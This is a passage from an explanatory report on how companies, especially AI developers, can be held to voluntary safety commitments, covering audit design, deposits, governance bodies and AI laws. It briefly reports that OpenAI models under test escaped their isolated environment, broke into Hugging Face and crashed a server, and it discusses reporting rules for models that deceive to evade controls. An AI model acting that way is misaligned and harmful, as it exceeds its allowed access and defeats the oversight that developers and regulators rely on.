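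Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

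Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half continued to hire their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
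- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The engineers also repeated some readings at plants that hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of particle readings were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

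| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | Engineers' particle readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, at random | 39% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, the reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. More honest auditors being attracted by the reform therefore can't explain the improvement.

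Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reform than at those that hired their own auditors (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the second group account for some of this difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution.

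### Which changes did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The best evidence is for the accuracy bonuses, because they began a year after the other changes. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reform had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. Something else could have changed that month, but the timing suggests that the bonuses mattered. There is weaker evidence that the repeat checks mattered too. Auditors became more accurate at plants outside the reform after engineers had recently rechecked one of their clients in that group.

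The changes also seem to depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would get work even with some repeat checks. Without checks, a dishonest auditor could keep the extra money from a higher fee. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

A Chinese reform shows how assignment can fail without the other protections. The government assigned companies to run cities' air monitors, in a way unrelated to the cities' characteristics. According to *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, cities then signed other contracts with their assigned companies, and pollution dropped around the time of signing. The reform increased these contracts where officials were young enough to be promoted, but not where they were 58 or older. A city that couldn't choose its monitoring company could apparently still offer it other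 business. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that plants or auditors might eventually have found a way around it, for example by colluding with the engineers.

### What carries over to companies' promises

In Gujarat, auditors misled the regulator even though the law required the audits and false reports could end an auditor's career. An audit of a voluntary promise may have neither a legal requirement nor a career penalty behind it. The six AI companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 will choose their own auditors unless the rules say otherwise. A large audit firm with a reputation to protect may resist pressure better than a small one in Gujarat, but Duflo and colleagues note that American markets with only a few big firms have also produced unreliable reports.

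Central payment would be easy to copy, since companies in an industry could pay into a common fund. Random assignment is harder to copy if few auditors understand the technology. An auditor may also need months to learn how a company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in complex industries.

Repeat checks work only for promises that two auditors can measure in the same way. A second auditor could rerun xAI's test of how often a model lies and compare the results. But if a company has promised "adequate" safeguards, two honest auditors could disagree, so their disagreement wouldn't show whether one of them had been lenient.

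Honest reporting also has to be backed by penalties. In Gujarat the reform did not significantly increase the share of readings within the legal limits, because the improvement came from the very dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the plant was less than 50% over. Plants just over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even though their auditors had also become more honest.

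## Contract terms, governance and law that keep commitments binding

Accurate measurement alone won't hold a company to a promise that has become expensive. To bind itself, a company can change the keep-or-drop condition, m × (S − R) ≤ E, by reducing the profit it gives up when it keeps the promise or increasing what it would lose by breaking it. It can also give the decision to someone who has no share in the profit.

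### Making the promise cheaper to keep

At a capacity of 250, the firm's cap costs it the profit on 150 batteries a month. Suppose it had instead promised to fit every battery with a cut-off device once sales passed 100 a month. If the device costs 15% of the profit on a battery, fitting 250 batteries costs the firm 37.5 a month, and its 40 of goodwill is enough to make it keep the promise. With the cap, that goodwill was enough only up to a capacity of 140. A safeguard that tightens as capacity grows is easier to keep than a cap because the company still profits from growing.

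AI developers' safety frameworks require stricter safeguards for more capable models, but this design fails if the company leaves the stricter safeguards unspecified. OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, was supposed to set out safeguards for the highest risk level before any model reached it. According to *Update* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not yet written those safeguards when it decided that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities. It paused some training and testing while it worked them out.

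An end date also limits the total cost of a promise. At a capacity of 250, a cap with a year to run costs the firm at most 1,800. But the date may arrive before anyone knows whether the batteries are safe.

A company can also make its promise conditional on what rivals do, but one careless company may then release all the others from theirs, as with the AI developers' pause promises. Such a clause would do less damage if an outside body had to confirm that the rival was careless, and if the company could lower its safeguards only to the rival's level and only until the rival improved.

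A company loses fewer customers by keeping an expensive safety commitment if the law holds its rivals to the same one. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, although it had lobbied against the state's AI safety law a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply, but that the rules might be needed anyway.

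### Raising the cost of leaving

The easiest improvement is to leave out any wording that cancels the promise, like the disclaimer that let Moderna withdraw its patent pledge. A company can also promise to give notice before it changes its terms, so that customers, employees and legislators can react before it gains anything from the change. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general requires 21 days' notice before changes to its mission or control, according to AI CERTs. A useful notice would print the old and new wording side by side so readers can see what changed. Developers' own accounts of their revisions have often left out the ways they weakened their commitments.

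A deposit raises the cost of breaking a commitment more directly. The company gives money to a trustee, who returns it if the company keeps its promise and pays it to someone else otherwise. Since the trustee already holds the money, nobody has to collect a fine.

American coal companies have had to provide something similar since 1977, when Congress required them to post a bond before mining to cover the cost of restoring the land. But regulators could let a financially strong company guarantee the work without setting money aside. Several of the largest producers were relying on such guarantees when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, which is why a deposit is safest in cash or with a bank.

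A contract can also let somebody outside the company enforce the promise. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. Clothing brands then signed an agreement with trade unions to have their suppliers' factories inspected and repaired, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. The unions brought cases against two brands, and both settled, one for $2.3 million.

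The unions had a reason to act because they represented the people in danger. Customers may enforce a safety promise poorly if breaking it gets them cheaper batteries or a more capable AI model sooner. A contract that protects bystanders should give someone who represents them the right to sue and enough information to discover a breach.

People without a contract may be able to sue for negligence after an accident. Wildeford writes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that the industry practices courts consider in such cases often begin as voluntary commitments. But someone usually has to be harmed before a negligence suit is possible, and Wildeford warns that an AI disaster could be too large for anyone to learn from it and try again.

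### Letting someone else decide

If an independent laboratory decides when the batteries are safe enough, the firm's managers can't declare them safe just to sell more. The arrangement is weaker if the managers choose the laboratory, as AI companies may choose their auditors under the 2026 White House accord.

California has begun to regulate such auditors. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two newly signed laws. One creates a framework for organisations that independently assess AI models, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law includes the random assignment and central payment of auditors that worked in Gujarat.

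Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. That duty makes it easier for directors to justify giving up profit for safety, but it seldom forces them to. Under Delaware law, generally only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives more power to outsiders. Its members have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic said in 2023 that they would eventually choose a majority of the company's board. Anthropic also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the members' consent. The trust did not prevent Anthropic from removing its general promise to pause. Its members may have thought the change was right, so this is only weak evidence that the trust can't restrain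 the company.

OpenAI provides better evidence because its equivalent body, a committee of the nonprofit that oversees the company, has used its powers. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they obtained 20 concessions. On safety and security, directors of the for-profit company may consider only its mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's committee can stop a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for two delays and had met no resistance. The length and cost of these delays aren't public, so the committee may not yet have faced an expensive decision.

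Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee is strong enough. Its members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Kolter was the only nonprofit board member who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to have a second such director within a year but hadn't named one after ten months.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 4 the models crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew, and a committee with the power to stop a release can do little about a dangerous test if nobody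 tells it.

The attorneys general can still act if the committee doesn't. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the break-in, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. AI CERTs reports that the agreement also lets California hire experts at OpenAI's expense. This gives the state more leverage over OpenAI than over a developer that never needed its permission to restructure.

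### Laws against deceptive statements

A company that has signed no contract can still face legal action for misleading people about its promises. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. In 2011 the commission accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled by accepting an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

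The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can fine a company that breaks an order, so the exit cost is low at first and much higher once an order is in place. A company can also stay within the law by changing what it tells the public. If the battery firm announces that it is lifting its cap and then sells 250, it may have broken its promise, but it hasn't deceived anyone about what it is doing now.

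People who relied on a promise before a company weakened it may have more protection. In a 2004 case, the Federal Trade Commission objected when Gateway Learning, an education company, weakened its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one. A regulator could make a similar argument for customers who paid in advance because of a safety promise, but it would be harder to make for the general public, who bought nothing.

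### What the AI laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. The law lets the developer choose the level of safety. It also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

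The same ban seems to cover claims about voluntary policies. A developer doesn't have to promise to pause, but it could break the law by falsely claiming to keep such a promise.

The rest of the law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers enforcement. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. Employees who work on serious safety risks can report violations to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate. These reports matter because the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out.

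New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A March 2026 amendment brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York also gave its financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York's law could become the stricter of the two.

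The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Gallagher compares the code to the American laws because signatories must also have and follow a safety framework.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
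|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks; signatories also follow a framework |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial regulator | European Commission |
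| Record by early December 2026 | Alleged violation; no penalty publicly announced | Not yet in force | Requests for information; formal cases possible within weeks |
| Can a developer weaken its own framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and a justification | Probably, unless the regulator's rules prevent it | Yes, but it must still reduce the risks |

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

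### The enforcement record so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law. OpenAI had classified its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI released it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that such safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work alone for long periods. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that two outside commentators found the wording clear. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law.

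The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different gap. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the state said the break-in did not meet the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

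The one exception is that a developer must also report a model that uses deception to evade its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion may be narrower, because it applies to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. Even so, the state would have needed to show that the models deceived OpenAI.

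According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026 and later requested information from both companies about the summer's incidents, having found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, with some thinking that its research exemption excludes such tests. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could begin that month. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that the decision might slip into January.

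### Complying with a weaker framework

A developer can lawfully weaken its framework under SB 53 and then comply with the weaker version. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but it needs nobody's approval, and the law doesn't require the reasons to be good. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 doesn't define a material change. The law therefore deters developers from breaking their commitments but does little to stop them from rewriting those commitments.

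Developers can also keep their stronger promises out of the document that the law enforces. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them.

OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project's accusation. Its new Frontier Governance Framework, written for California's law and the European code, leaves out the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. The older policy commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the new one allows it to seek outside input. Not For Private Gain argues that the omissions cast doubt on OpenAI's commitment to everything it left out. But OpenAI was following its voluntary policy when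 it paused some of its work on Astra that summer, so a promise can affect what a company does even without a legal penalty.

California may close this gap. In November 2026, the Governor of California published recommendations that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. A company that revised its own framework would then still have to meet the minimum standards. Gallagher compares this with accounting, where companies don't write the standards their auditors check them against. These are only recommendations, and in March the White House called on Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so, those laws could no longer deter companies from abandoning their commitments.

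### Rewriting the battery firm's promise

Suppose the battery firm makes this promise when it can make 80 batteries a month:

> We plan to limit sales of our new battery while we learn more about its safety. We will review this policy from time to time. This statement describes our current intentions, which may change.

When its capacity reaches 250, the firm could sell every battery it makes and deny having broken its word. It gave no number, didn't explain what it needed to learn and reserved the right to change its mind. A stricter version might read:

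> We will sell no more than 100 of these batteries a month, to customers of any kind. The cap ends when a laboratory chosen by the fire service reports that 500 batteries have run for a year with no more than one fire. We have paid a deposit of 1,800 to a trustee. If we exceed the cap, the trustee will give the deposit to the fire service, which may also ask a court to stop further sales. We will change these terms only if the laboratory agrees, and only after publishing the old and new wording for 90 days.

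The firm can no longer exempt business customers or declare the batteries safe on its own authority. The test is also strict enough to be useful. If one battery in 100 caught fire each year, we would expect five fires among the 500, and the design would have only about a 4% chance of passing. At a rate of one in 1,000, the chance would be about 91%.

If the second line opens with a year of the test left, breaking the promise would earn the firm an extra 150 a month, or 1,800 over the year. But the firm would lose 480 in goodwill and its whole deposit of 1,800, leaving it 480 worse off. The table shows how this result changes with the capacity or the remaining time, ignoring the court.

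| Monthly capacity | Months left | Gain from breaking the promise, after lost goodwill | Deposit | What a purely profit-seeking firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 0 | 1,800 | Keeps the promise |
| 250 | 12 | 1,320 | 1,800 | Keeps the promise |
| 250 | 24 | 2,640 | 1,800 | Breaks it |
| 400 | 12 | 3,120 | 1,800 | Breaks it |

The deposit is too small if the test overruns by a year or the factory grows to 400. If the batteries fail the test, the cap has no end date, and any fixed deposit would eventually be too small. The court order matters most in these cases because it would prevent the firm from paying to escape the cap.

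The firm could promise to increase the deposit before each expansion, but it might break that promise too. It is safer to pay before ordering the machines, for the same reason that the FDA now wants drug trials to begin before approval. At an interest rate of 6%, tying up 1,800 costs the firm 9 a month while it is earning 80. The cap costs it nothing at that point, so paying the 9 is better evidence of commitment than years of selling 80 batteries.

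The deposit could also pay for itself by persuading the safety-minded engineers from the earlier example to join. They would have good reason to believe the firm's promise, because breaking it during the ten months that matter to them would earn the firm 1,500, which is less than the deposit.

### Allowing revision at a price

The main objection to these terms is that they could hold a company to a bad promise. Suppose the firm discovers after three months that every fire came from one faulty charger, which it has since replaced. The cap would then keep batteries from people who want them without preventing any fires.

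Wildeford cites America's environmental review law, which has delayed clean energy projects for years, as an example of rigid rules doing harm. He argues that voluntary commitments let companies find out what works before governments turn it into law, as happened in aviation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a related case for laws that require transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

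Strict terms could also discourage companies from promising anything. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote thin frameworks for California's law and promised more in documents the state couldn't enforce, which suggests that the danger is real. If a regulator made every voluntary policy binding, companies might soon shorten their policies.

These are good arguments against promises that nobody can change, but a company can make a promise revisable without being free to revise it whenever it likes. The FDA has such a system for medical devices that use AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes it as a way to handle devices that evolve after they go on sale. The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The battery firm's laboratory could likewise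 agree in advance that the cap will end early if the firm traces the fires to a replaceable part and the new part passes a test.

Nobody can foresee every discovery, so the firm could also be allowed to exceed its cap of 100 batteries by paying into a fund for victims. Suppose a fire does damage worth 50 times the profit on a battery, and the laboratory estimates that 1% of batteries will catch fire during their lifetime. The expected damage per battery is then half the profit on it. If the firm had to pay that amount for each battery above the cap, it would keep the other half of the profit and would choose to expand. If the estimate were 3%, the payment would be 1.5 times the profit, and the firm would stop at 100. The firm could then profit from evidence that its batteries are safe, but not merely from having a larger factory.

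Companies might treat a fine as the price of breaking a commitment, much as parents at day-care centres in Haifa seem to have stopped feeling obliged to arrive on time once they were charged a small fine for lateness. Fines are also a poor way to limit harm that no payment could repair, such as a pandemic started with an AI model's help. For commitments about such dangers, it would be better to require an independent body to approve any weakening and publish its reasons, while letting the company strengthen its safeguards without approval. An emergency exception could expire automatically after a month or two.

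Somebody must also be responsible for revising a promise that has gone out of date. OpenAI said it would review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 the framework had gone 17 months without an update, according to Not For Private Gain. The framework also didn't mention that the nonprofit's committee could stop a release.

Companies will have less reason to avoid strong promises if they get something in return. The FDA lets drugmakers sell a drug earlier if they promise to run a trial, and a government could similarly reward AI companies that make binding commitments, such as with a contract or faster approval. Minimum standards would also make it less attractive to avoid promises, because a company that promised nothing would still have to meet them.
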